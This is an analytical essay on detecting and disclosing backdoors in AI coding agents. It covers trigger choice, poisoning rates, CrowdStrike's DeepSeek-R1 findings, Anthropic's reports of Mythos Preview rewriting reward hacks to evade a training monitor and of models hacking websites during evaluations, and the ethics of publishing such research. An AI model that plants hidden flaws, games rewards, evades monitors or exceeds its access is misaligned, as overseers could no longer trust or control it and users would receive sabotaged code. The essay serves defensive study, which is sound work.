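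For targeted red-teaming, the bank lists triggers an attacker might choose: its own name, its subsidiaries, the libraries it uses and future dates. Microsoft, quoted by ITPro, gives the example of a trigger that activates when the clock passes midnight into 2027, so testers should set the agent's clock forward. The bank may find a backdoor that the developer's tests could not. *AI Integrity* describes one that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of American code and a company name that doesn't appear in the developer's tests. The bank's files would contain both. But the same paper describes an attacker whose agents inside a target company plant a secret passphrase in selected files, and the bank's testers would have no reason to guess it.

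The bank then compares the agent's weights with those of its base model, which could expose a few rewritten neurons. Running the red-team prompts through both models also shows whether a suspicious behaviour came from the fine-tuning. Neither comparison reveals a backdoor that was already in the base model.

Limits on the agent's permissions reduce the damage a backdoor can do, though they don't detect it. The bank follows Microsoft's advice on isolation, outgoing traffic and human approval, and keeps passwords for live systems out of the agent's reach. These limits would stop an attempt to fetch an attacker's program, but not a flawed login function that a programmer reads, approves and installs.

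Someone independent of the project then decides whether to sign off. This person needs the authority to refuse and shouldn't report to the manager who is waiting for the agent. Because they are new to the evidence, they may notice that nobody tested future dates or that the scan covered an earlier version, but they can't notice a fact that is missing from all the evidence.

The assurance case covers only one version, so the bank repeats the relevant checks after every update, including changes to the weights, the conversation template or the agent's tools. The bank can rerun its old prompts and compare the new answers with the earlier ones, but this would not reveal a backdoor that was in both versions.

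### Deploy, restrict or reject

The person who signs off doesn't need to know the exact probability of a backdoor. Suppose the agent saves the bank €1 million a year, a backdoor would cost it €200 million if the agent had free access, and restrictions would cut that loss to €5 million. The restrictions themselves cost €60,000 a year in slower work. If p is the probability that the agent has a backdoor that does this damage within a year, the expected costs are

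deploy freely: €200,000,000 × p

restrict: €60,000 + €5,000,000 × p

reject: €1,000,000

Restricting is the cheapest option for any p between about 1 in 3,250 and 19%, so the bank can be very unsure about p and still make the right choice.

However, the €5 million figure holds only if the reviewers catch most of the flaws. If they catch none, a backdoor that writes insecure code could cost the full €200 million despite the restrictions, and the bank should reject the agent once p exceeds about 0.5%. The bank may therefore benefit more from finding out how good the reviewers are than from running a second scan.

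### When a test finds something

Suppose the agent writes worse code when a file mentions one of the bank's subsidiaries. The testers first have to reproduce the result with new tasks and enough answers to rule out chance. They then isolate the trigger by removing parts of the prompt, replacing the subsidiary's name with similar ones and measuring how often the flaw appears with and without the name. If the effect is real, the bank should suspend the agent and save the files and logs before anyone changes them.

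Working out whether somebody planted the behaviour is harder. There is hardly any innocent explanation for an agent running a command when it sees an arbitrary string, but there may be several for its code getting slightly worse on a particular topic. A deliberate trigger can also be harmless, since some developers plant one as a "fingerprint" to prove that a model is theirs. Microsoft says its scanner may miss these fingerprints. The best evidence of intent is usually in the training data and access logs, which the supplier holds.

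The bank should privately send the supplier the prompts, the answers and the file's hash, and ask whether earlier checkpoints behave the same way. If the supplier is a suspect, the bank also needs an outside investigator.

Replacing the model is usually safer than repairing it, because neither further training nor the steering that Harabor and colleagues tried reliably disables a backdoor. Blocking the trigger works only if the testers found the real trigger. The bank also has to recheck the code the agent has already written.

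### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, reports a finding that is hard to classify. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model, without the filters of DeepSeek's own app. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only the standing instructions, for example by adding that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the code for security. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

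DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any added words and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned a control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this difference of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50%, measured relative to the 19%. If the added words were treated as a backdoor trigger, the attack success rate would be 27.2% and the false trigger rate 19%. About 70% of the vulnerable programs written with the trigger would have been vulnerable without it.

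The Tibet result on its own is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the answers were independent, chance would produce an increase this large in about 1.5% of comparisons, or about twice in 120. The pattern across topics is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. A team repeating only the Tibet comparison would need about 410 answers with the Tibet wording and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

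In a follow-up, the researchers included several of the sensitive terms in a request for a website. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administration page that anyone could open without logging in. In 35% of attempts, it stored passwords insecurely or with no protection. A request for a football fan site also led to flaws, but they were much less severe.

The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the whole answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so it concludes that the refusals come from the weights. Training a model to avoid a political subject is deliberate, but it is different from training it to write insecure code when that subject comes up.

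CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, and that this affected its code. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, since their models learned hidden conditions that nobody had planted. The small effect is also consistent with an accident, but an attacker might choose a small effect on purpose. In a scenario in *AI Integrity*, a sabotaged agent adds flaws at a rate that is normal for AI-written code.

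The tests therefore show a condition that probably affects the code the model writes, but they don't show that anyone planted a backdoor. DeepSeek's training data could help settle whether anyone did, especially if it contained insecure programs paired with these words. An organisation working with Uyghur groups would have good reason to avoid the model either way. The cause matters more for deciding whether to trust DeepSeek's other models.

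Incident databases don't establish the cause either. The OECD entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded an earlier account of CrowdStrike's experiment as an AI incident, citing indirect harm from biased outputs. Such harm can occur without anyone intending it.

A smaller model, built by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, showed the same biases, often more strongly. A buyer who knew only that the model was based on Llama would have no reason to test for these biases. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an agent thoroughly in the environment where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough.

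### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 is close to an assurance case. In it, Anthropic argues from numbered claims that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals. The first is that the company's usual training rarely produces such goals. The second is that Anthropic found none in its tests, and the third is that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests.

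These claims are much weaker against a backdoor. Hiding a goal throughout testing takes skill, but a backdoored model doesn't need that skill because it doesn't misbehave until the trigger appears. Anthropic acknowledges much of this problem, saying that it can't definitively rule out poisoning and that it expects backdoors to be "especially difficult to catch". It therefore assumes that rare, undiscovered misbehaviour may exist and relies partly on monitoring and security to limit the harm, much as the bank relies on permissions.

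The first claim also relies on experience with earlier models. Anthropic notes that poisoning could make a new model behave very differently even if its training method had not changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compares the model with an earlier one that had very low risk, and states that the new model is no more capable overall and has no new concerning properties. Such a comparison is reasonable for gradual changes but provides little evidence about whether new data introduced a backdoor.

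Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of the system that monitors training. A key part of the system reliably flagged data that earlier research had shown to cause broad misbehaviour. It also detected about 90% of the tested "reward hacks", which are ways of getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. The test did not include planted backdoors.

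Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite reward hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. No hack avoided a severe rating after a single rewrite. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard on the monitor, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But a malicious employee with access to the monitor could practise against it in the same way.

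The update lists a backdoor from poisoned data among the problems detectable in post-training data. This is too optimistic for a backdoor like Hu and colleagues', which entered during pretraining and survived clean post-training. The update has a separate category for bad behaviour learned only in pretraining, which it describes as harder to detect but treats as less severe, because there is no reason to expect accidental misbehaviour to be strategic or covert. That reasoning does not apply to an attacker, who would make the backdoor covert on purpose.

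The word "backdoor" also appears in these documents in another sense. A review by the research organisation METR (2026) lists the risks in Anthropic's report on sabotage, including code backdoors and the poisoning of future models' training data. These are things Claude might do to other systems, which is a separate issue from whether somebody has planted a backdoor in Claude.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report counts data poisoning as a cause of "engineered" misalignment, meaning deliberately created misbehaviour. Anthropic was less confident that it could rule out unknown problems that appear only in certain contexts than widespread ones. thezvi finds Anthropic's arguments here weak and mostly based on past experience. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised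 its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

### Whether compliance rewards paperwork

Anthropic's reports contain a lot of detail, but a detailed document isn't the same as an effective search for backdoors. Critics of compliance can turn this into a general charge:

1. Authorities and customers can check documents much more easily than they can check a model for backdoors.
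2. Companies put their effort into what outsiders check.
3. Better documents don't help anyone find a backdoor.
4. Compliance therefore moves effort from detection to paperwork, and makes people more confident than they should be.

The first premise is sound, since none of the main laws and standards specifies a test for detecting backdoors. The second is plausible but overstated. A supplier would lose customers if someone found a backdoor in its model, so it has its own reason to look for one. That reason is fairly weak when customers are unlikely to find the backdoor, and *AI Integrity* doubts that market incentives alone will fund the necessary research and engineering.

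The third premise is the easiest to dispute, since the bank can't compare its agent with the base model unless a record identifies the base model. But many records don't help in this way, and a correct list of datasets doesn't reveal that one of them is poisoned.

There is also evidence that a formal report can give too much confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a 2017 article by Rae and Alexander on "probative blindness", their term for safety work that provides assurance even when the assurance is unwarranted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a possible example. When Anthropic published its February report, its bioweapon filters were already missing from the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on its models, but the report did not include those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic originally rated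 the risk its models posed in February as "very low" and now rates it as low. It adds that the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

Defenders of compliance reply that records and separate duties are also meant to deter insiders from planting backdoors. *AI Integrity* recommends strict access controls, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and auditable records of training data. An employee who needs a colleague's approval to change the data must deceive that colleague or recruit an accomplice, and the log will later show who made the change. These controls probably deter some insiders, but the number is hard to measure because an insider who gives up leaves no trace.

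Version records are more clearly useful for later investigation. In the *AI Integrity* scenario, a developer discovers after nine months that its coding agent had a backdoor. Nobody can tell safe code from sabotaged code, so governments and companies have to rewrite years of software. Suppose instead that a bank using the agent had recorded which version wrote each change. If the agent made 30,000 changes in those nine months and only 4,000 came from the backdoored version, the bank could review those 4,000 first.

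thezvi reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. Its monitoring had failed, but it could still find the incidents in its records. An outside audit would add a check that doesn't depend on the company noticing its own mistakes. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but, according to thezvi, had not done so.

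An organisation can also include a measured detection rate in its compliance documents. The bank could have someone outside the project add 20 deliberately flawed changes to the reviewers' queue and, before the code goes live, remove any that the reviewers approve. If the reviewers caught 12, their detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The person who signs off the release would then have a figure for the weakest part of the assurance case, and the team would have to get better at finding flaws to improve that figure.

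## Whether research on backdoor attacks should be published

Researchers have to plant backdoors to measure how well reviewers or scanners detect them. Attackers could use the same techniques, so researchers have to decide how much of their work to publish.

### What a researcher can release

Nearly all research on backdoors is dual-use, meaning it serves both defence and attack, so being dual-use isn't enough to decide whether a paper should be published. It is more useful to compare how much a particular release would help each side, given what that side would have known anyway.

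Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that researchers can publish some products of a project and withhold others. A project on backdoors can have six such products.

| What researchers can release | How it helps defenders | How it helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a weakness | Gives them a reason to look for it | Gives them a reason to try it |
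| Its measured size | Shows how strong a defence has to be | Shows how much poison to plant, without the cost of trial runs |
| The method | Lets them build test models and check the results | Provides a plan for anyone able to carry it out |
| The code | Saves them time | Saves them time and makes up for a lack of skill |
| The poisoned data | Provides examples for testing filters | Provides text to plant, though developers can search for exact copies |
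| The backdoored model | Provides a target for scanners | Provides a file to pass on under another name, if the payload is harmful |

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Releasing code extends this zone to less skilled people, and releasing a trained model extends it to people who couldn't afford to train one.

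Suppose 1,000 people want to backdoor a model. Of these, 50 could work out a method alone, another 150 could apply one from a paper, and 300 more would also need the code. If everyone who can attack does so once and there is no defence, 50 attacks succeed without publication. Publishing the method raises the number of attacks to 200, so fewer will succeed only if publication helps defenders stop more than 75% of them. If the researchers also publish the code, there are 500 attacks and defenders have to stop more than 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the benefit to defenders may justify publishing a method without justifying publishing the code.

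Shevlane and Dafoe weigh only the effects on security. Openness also advances science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a release that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worthwhile.

### The case for publication

Supporters of publication argue that defenders can't test for a weakness they don't know about. Before the 250-document study, for example, a developer might have believed that a larger training corpus made poisoning harder. Critics can reply that researchers could privately warn the few companies that train the largest models. Those companies might already know, since Shevlane and Dafoe expect large technology companies to be among the defenders best able to find such weaknesses themselves. But a private warning wouldn't reach the many organisations that download and fine-tune open-weight models, or buyers who need to know what to ask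 a supplier. Their need for information is a strong reason to publish the existence and size of a weakness, but a much weaker reason to publish code.

Another common argument for publishing is that capable attackers would find the method anyway. In 2019 two master's students rebuilt a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to show that withholding part of a project doesn't stop others from reproducing it. Shevlane and Dafoe object that the argument considers only the most capable attackers, when many others have less talent and computing power. Pretraining experiments are also expensive. Hu and colleagues needed 16 high-end chips for four and a half days to pretrain each of their 4B models. An attacker who reads their paper learns what worked without paying for the experiments.

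Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning is much cheaper than planting one in pretraining. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. After ten poisoned examples, an open-weight model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The test took about an hour and cost less than $100. Paxton-Fear is a specialist, so her test doesn't show that a novice could do the same, but attackers with her skills don't need to wait for a research paper. The argument that attackers would find a method anyway is therefore stronger for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

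Researchers also need realistic backdoors to test detection methods. *Watch the Weights*, for instance, gave far more false alarms when other researchers tried it on their own agents. Attackers could use a public collection of test models to learn what scanners miss, so critics might prefer researchers to share the models only with trusted teams. That would exclude outsiders who might find a scanner's faults, and it is unnecessary if the payload is harmless, as in the Gaperon models, whose backdoors only switch the output language. However, harmful backdoors may work differently inside a model, so a scanner that finds harmless ones may miss them.

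### The case against publication

Many arguments for publication come from software security, where researchers usually warn the maker of a flawed program and later publish the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws themselves, so keeping them secret gives little protection.

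According to Shevlane and Dafoe, AI researchers borrowed this reasoning without checking that the same conditions hold in their field. When OpenAI delayed the release of the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics used ideas from the same field to argue for full release.

Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. A backdoored model is more like these locks than like a program with a bug, because its developer may have to retrain it from an earlier checkpoint and can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

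The best defense of publishing research on poisoning is that poisoning can't put a backdoor into a model that has finished training, so publication mainly puts future models at risk, and their developers still have time to act. This defense works for poisoned web text but not for methods that alter finished weights, because an attacker can apply those to any open-weight model already in circulation. It also doesn't justify publishing the trigger of a harmful backdoor in a model that people are using, since anyone could then activate it in every copy.

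Critics also argue that publication makes attacks easier for less skilled people. But skill is not always the main obstacle. Getting enough poisoned documents into a training corpus can be harder, and Hu and colleagues' code doesn't help with that. Once the documents are there, though, a better method can make a large difference. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the corpus in each case. For file-path triggers, the 4B agent's attack success rate was 3.2% with the older method and 92.7% with the one they devised.

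Withholding code probably protects less than it did when Shevlane and Dafoe were writing. They expected attackers with little skill to struggle without it, but coding agents can now write much of the code from a paper's description.

Another concern is that defences lag behind attacks and may not catch up. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment with Grover, a 2019 model that could write and detect fake news. After a filter removed the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. An attacker could similarly use a public backdoor scanner to discard the backdoors it detects and keep the rest.

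Supporters reply that people can't defend against attacks they don't know about, so secrecy would lengthen the delay before a defence is developed. This is convincing where a good defence is possible. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors evade every efficient test, so publication can't lead to an efficient test for those. It can at most persuade buyers to choose suppliers more carefully and limit what a model is allowed to do.

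Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software security research does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits human habits, which are hard to change. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices. This reason applies less to backdoors, because developers can change how they collect data and train models without the public having to change its habits. Publishing research on backdoors therefore probably helps defenders more than publishing research on faking voices, but less than publishing an ordinary software flaw.

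On balance, researchers should usually publish the existence and measured size of a weakness, because many defenders need this information and can act on it. Backdoored models with harmless payloads are also worth releasing. Whether to publish the method is harder to decide, since other researchers can't check a result without it. Code and poisoned data for an attack that survives a developer's normal training need a stronger justification, such as evidence that they help people build a defence.

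### The reasons for publishing the 250-document study

Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their study could make malicious people more likely to attempt poisoning. They argue that the risk is limited because they didn't demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training. They add that other researchers had already published the attacks and argued that poisoning pretraining data was practical. They released no code or data that might help an attacker.

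The researchers wanted publication to keep defenders from being surprised by attacks they thought impossible. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, hoped to "spur others to take defensive action".

The lack of a complete attack was a good reason for publishing in 2025, but it no longer held a year later, when Hu and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor that survived post-training, though they used far more poison. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend considering whole strands of research as well as individual papers, because each paper may add only a modest risk while a series adds a large one.

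They would also reject the argument that the attacks were already in the literature. Any research team can say that its paper adds little, so they think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for a team that expects a rival to publish soon, but it is less convincing when the earlier work is already public, because an attacker can read it whatever the team decides.

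Withholding the code probably made little difference, because the poisoned documents were so simple that Anthropic described how to make them in three short steps in its public account of the study.

Anthropic gives another reason why knowing the number 250 is of limited use to attackers. It argues that their main difficulty is getting any text they control into the training data, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Anthropic offers no experiment to support this. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels, and a developer might well cut or discard a page that long. Souly and colleagues also found that each poisoned example had less effect when many appeared in the same training batch, possibly because a model needs several successive updates to learn the backdoor.

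Anthropic is probably right that the exact number helps attackers less than the general finding does. An attacker who assumed that poisoning a large model takes millions of documents might never have tried, but might reconsider after learning that a few hundred can be enough for a simple backdoor.

### Whether poisoning favours the defender

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. If so, publishing research on these attacks should help defenders more than attackers, since defenders can still respond after the attacker has committed to a plan. How well this argument holds depends on who the attacker is.

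An outsider who poisons web pages has to commit to her attack before she knows which filters the developer will use or how it will train the model. A developer that kept a copy of the corpus can inspect it years later with methods that didn't exist when she wrote the pages.

Inspecting the data last is an advantage only if the inspection works. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch almost every poisoned document. They add that a filter would have little to detect when a rule is stated in ordinary prose, with a trigger such as a normal file path.

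Their own experiments give mixed support for the claim about recall. With the rare-string trigger, a 4B agent trained on the full amount of poison produced the payload on 20.0% of prompts, with 32 tries per prompt. With about a tenth of the poison, or 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%. This suggests that a filter with 90% recall might have nearly eliminated the backdoor. However, a 1.7B agent trained on a smaller corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, so they don't establish how good a filter has to be.

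The outsider can also try again with the next model, and if developers publish their filters, she can write new pages that pass them. Anthropic's "somewhat" therefore seems about right for this attacker, but only for developers that keep and inspect their data.

A supplier that ships a tampered checkpoint is in a much better position, because it can test the model against every public scanner before release and the buyer usually can't inspect the training data. The buyer's one remaining advantage is that it can rescan the file when better tools appear.

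The proofs by Kaneko and by Goldwasser and colleagues support the same conclusion. Anthropic's claim was about poisoned training data, so the supplier is not a counterexample to it. But the claim shouldn't be used to justify publishing backdoor research in general.

A published defence may help a dishonest supplier more than a published attack would, because the supplier already knows how to change a model's weights but needs to know what buyers will check. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "transferability" for the way knowledge produced for one side can be converted for use by the other. Keeping scanners secret would be a poor solution, however, because most buyers couldn't use them and independent researchers couldn't find their faults.

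### Impact statements in two 2026 papers

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) discusses dual use in its impact statement, a short passage on the possible consequences of the research. The researchers studied how the Gaperon models' triggers work internally, looking at attention heads, the parts of each layer that compute attention weights. They ranked the heads by how much they contributed to the response to a trigger, and again by how much they contributed to the choice of output language in ordinary text. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings. The backdoor seems to reuse parts of the model that already control language rather than separate ones.

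In their impact statement, Lasnier and colleagues write that they used public models with harmless triggers, introduced no new attack and did not make backdoors easier to insert. They hope the work will redirect effort away from scanners that look for unusual activations, which may miss backdoors of this kind.

Lasnier and colleagues claim that they introduced no new attack, and checking the paper easily confirms this. They also claim to have made attacks no easier, which they argue for but did not measure. This is plausible, but an attacker could also benefit from learning that one type of scanner has a blind spot. Defenders probably gain more, because they may be relying on such a scanner. However, the paper doesn't offer them a working replacement, and Lasnier and colleagues caution against using their findings as a defence without further tests.

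Hu and colleagues present a new and much stronger attack, and they made their code public without a written explanation. Their paper has no ethics or impact statement. They discuss defences such as filtering data, isolating agents and asking a person to approve risky commands, but they didn't test whether any of these stops their backdoor. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, had also worked on the 250-document study, which withheld its code partly to avoid helping attackers, even though its attack was less dangerous.

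There is a reasonable case for releasing this code, since realistic test models are expensive to develop and the code could help other researchers build them and look for a defence. An impact statement would have been a good place to make that case and explain why the benefit outweighed the risk.

Two papers can't show what is typical of the field. A systematic study would have to compare many impact statements with what the researchers released, which defences they tested and whether anyone later misused the work.

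### What followed publication

The 250-document study seems to have encouraged some people to try poisoning. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that began three months after the study came out. Its organisers, who regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, ask website owners to add hidden links to data that will damage any model trained on it, such as code with logic errors. Red Hot Cyber and Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* both trace the idea largely to Anthropic's research, but they rely on the same reporting by The Register, so they don't confirm each other independently.

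Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general and has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor attack. The study's models still worked normally without the trigger, so it is not evidence that a few hundred documents can reduce a model's overall quality. It is unclear whether the campaign has damaged any model, but it is an example of the risk that Anthropic acknowledged when it published the study.

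Other poisoning campaigns have a weaker connection to research. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses data poisoning. Such groups plant false stories, one of which led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false page even if no model has trained on it, so this isn't evidence of successful poisoning in the sense used here.

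The warning has also reached potential defenders, though not always accurately. *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an ExecutiveGov article for the US defence sector, cites the study to explain why the military should protect its training data. It claims that 250 documents can backdoor a model of any size, but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. The article advertises a conference panel on the subject, which suggests more awareness of poisoning but doesn't show that defences have improved.

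Investigators do not appear to have traced any confirmed malicious backdoor to a published paper. This is only weak evidence that publication is safe, because an investigator who found a backdoor might not be able to tell where the attacker learned the method.

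## How backdoor research is carried out and disclosed

Backdoor research can do harm before anyone publishes it. Researchers may experiment on people without their consent or lose control of a model they have poisoned.

### Consent, bystanders and containment

Researchers need consent from the people whose behaviour they test, such as programmers who review code. They also have to consider bystanders whom the test could harm, such as people who later run that code. Containment means keeping the flawed code, data or model where it can't reach bystanders.

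At American universities, an institutional review board (IRB) oversees research on human subjects, so it may not review the work of a team that trains a dangerous model on its own servers. The usual ethical standard for computing research is the Menlo Report of 2012. It asks researchers to respect the autonomy of everyone affected, including people they aren't directly studying, and to weigh the probable harm against the benefit.

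### The Linux kernel patches

Developers called maintainers review every proposed change, or patch, to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested whether maintainers would accept patches that each fixed a small problem while introducing a hidden security flaw. A timeline quoted in *Re* (Cook, 2021), a message to the kernel's mailing list, shows that they sent the patches under false identities. The experiment didn't involve a language model, but a bank that relies on programmers to catch a coding agent's flaws also needs to know whether its reviewers would miss them.

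IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the researchers' paper, later counted five patches. Three contained flaws, and the maintainers accepted none of those. Of the other two, one was unrelated to the study and the other was a valid fix, which the conference found had gone into the kernel. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) instead counts four patches in the study and reports that all of them stopped at the review stage.

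The university's IRB considered the experiment only after it had ended. The paper's four reviewers had rated it in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. When the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, people objected, and the conference chairs asked the researchers to consult the IRB. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, so the conference kept the paper. The full programme committee examined the documents the following spring and concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. It also admitted that the chairs should not have accepted an IRB decision made after the experiment.

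The maintainers had already lost patience when the same research group sent five patches from another project in April 2021. The university says these patches were poor but sent in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, banned the whole university from contributing. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 earlier changes linked to the university. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, they found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing, and most of the others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. Cook, who sat on the board that ran the recheck, distinguished the unintentional errors in these changes from the deliberate flaws of August 2020. Three flawed patches had therefore created work for dozens of people, and the ban also affected university staff and students who had nothing to do with the study.

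Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on 26 April, before the committee could vote on retracting it. They wrote that they should have asked the community's leaders to approve the goals and methods beforehand, and that they didn't want the paper to serve as a model for others. The committee found that the study had broken the Menlo Report's principles on both autonomy and the balance of harm and benefit.

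Some readers thought the reaction was excessive. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one argued that the flawed patches could equally have come from an intelligence agency, and that comparing them to medical experiments trivialised those experiments. One of the four researchers who had complained to the conference replied that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm. The first commenter is right that a real saboteur wouldn't ask permission, which is a good reason to test how well maintainers spot sabotage. But the University of Minnesota researchers could have tested this with maintainers who had agreed to take part.

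The committee believed that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. Volunteers who know they are being watched may read more carefully than a busy maintainer, so a simulation can't fully reproduce normal conditions, but the real experiment was too small to reveal much about them. Three rejections are compatible, at 95% confidence, with maintainers accepting up to 63% of flawed patches, since (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05. The maintainers may also have rejected the patches for reasons other than the planted flaws, so the rejections are poor evidence that they would notice sabotage.

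In a better test, maintainers would agree to receive some flawed patches at unannounced times over six months, and a colleague who knew about the test would stop any that they approved. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require the explicit agreement of each developer involved, so permission from the project's leaders would not be enough. The guidelines add that developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, but not intentionally flawed ones.

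### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The model otherwise answered normally, so the question about the Moon was the trigger and the false answer was the payload. Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

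In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin say the project was purely educational and meant to show why people need to know where a model comes from. They also invite readers to join the waiting list for AICert, Mithril's tool for proving how a model was trained. The warning may still be right, but Mithril had a commercial reason to make it dramatic.

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the upload page carried a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention that the model gave a false answer. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the page for breaking its rule against intentionally deceptive content. Huynh and Hardouin write that Hugging Face acted because Mithril had publicly admitted what it had done, so the removal is not evidence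 that Hugging Face would have found the model by itself.

Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face before the upload but hadn't mentioned its plan. Huynh, the company's chief executive, told Vice that the model was weak and almost identical to the original, so the consequences were minor. He accepted that more coordination could have been useful.

Mithril could have done most of this work without uploading the model publicly, including comparing the altered model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%, but this is weak evidence that benchmarks miss false facts, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space travel.

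Finding out whether the platform would accept the misspelt name, and whether the name would fool anyone, required an upload, but an unaltered copy of GPT-J-6B would have tested both without spreading a false answer. Hugging Face could also have agreed to the test in advance. The download count doesn't show how many people the name fooled. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. If he was wrong, some people received an altered model without knowing it.

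### Harmless payloads and declared triggers

A safer experiment uses a private copy of the training data and a computer that can't reach the internet. The researchers label every poisoned file, limit who can copy the finished model and decide beforehand when to delete it. If the payload contacts a server, they can use an address permanently reserved for examples, because someone could later register a made-up address and receive data from any leaked copy of the model.

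Researchers who train a poisoned model privately can't tell whether the poisoned pages would get through another developer's crawler and filters. They could publish harmless pages with unique phrases and later check whether a model had memorised them. This would help to show whether outside text reaches the training data, without planting a backdoor.

Researchers can also choose a payload that would do little damage if the model spread outside the lab. In the Gaperon family, for example, Latin triggers only switch the output from English to French or German. The developers announced the triggers when they released the models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report success rates of up to 99%. Software can recognise the output language, so researchers can measure how often the backdoor works without generating anything dangerous.

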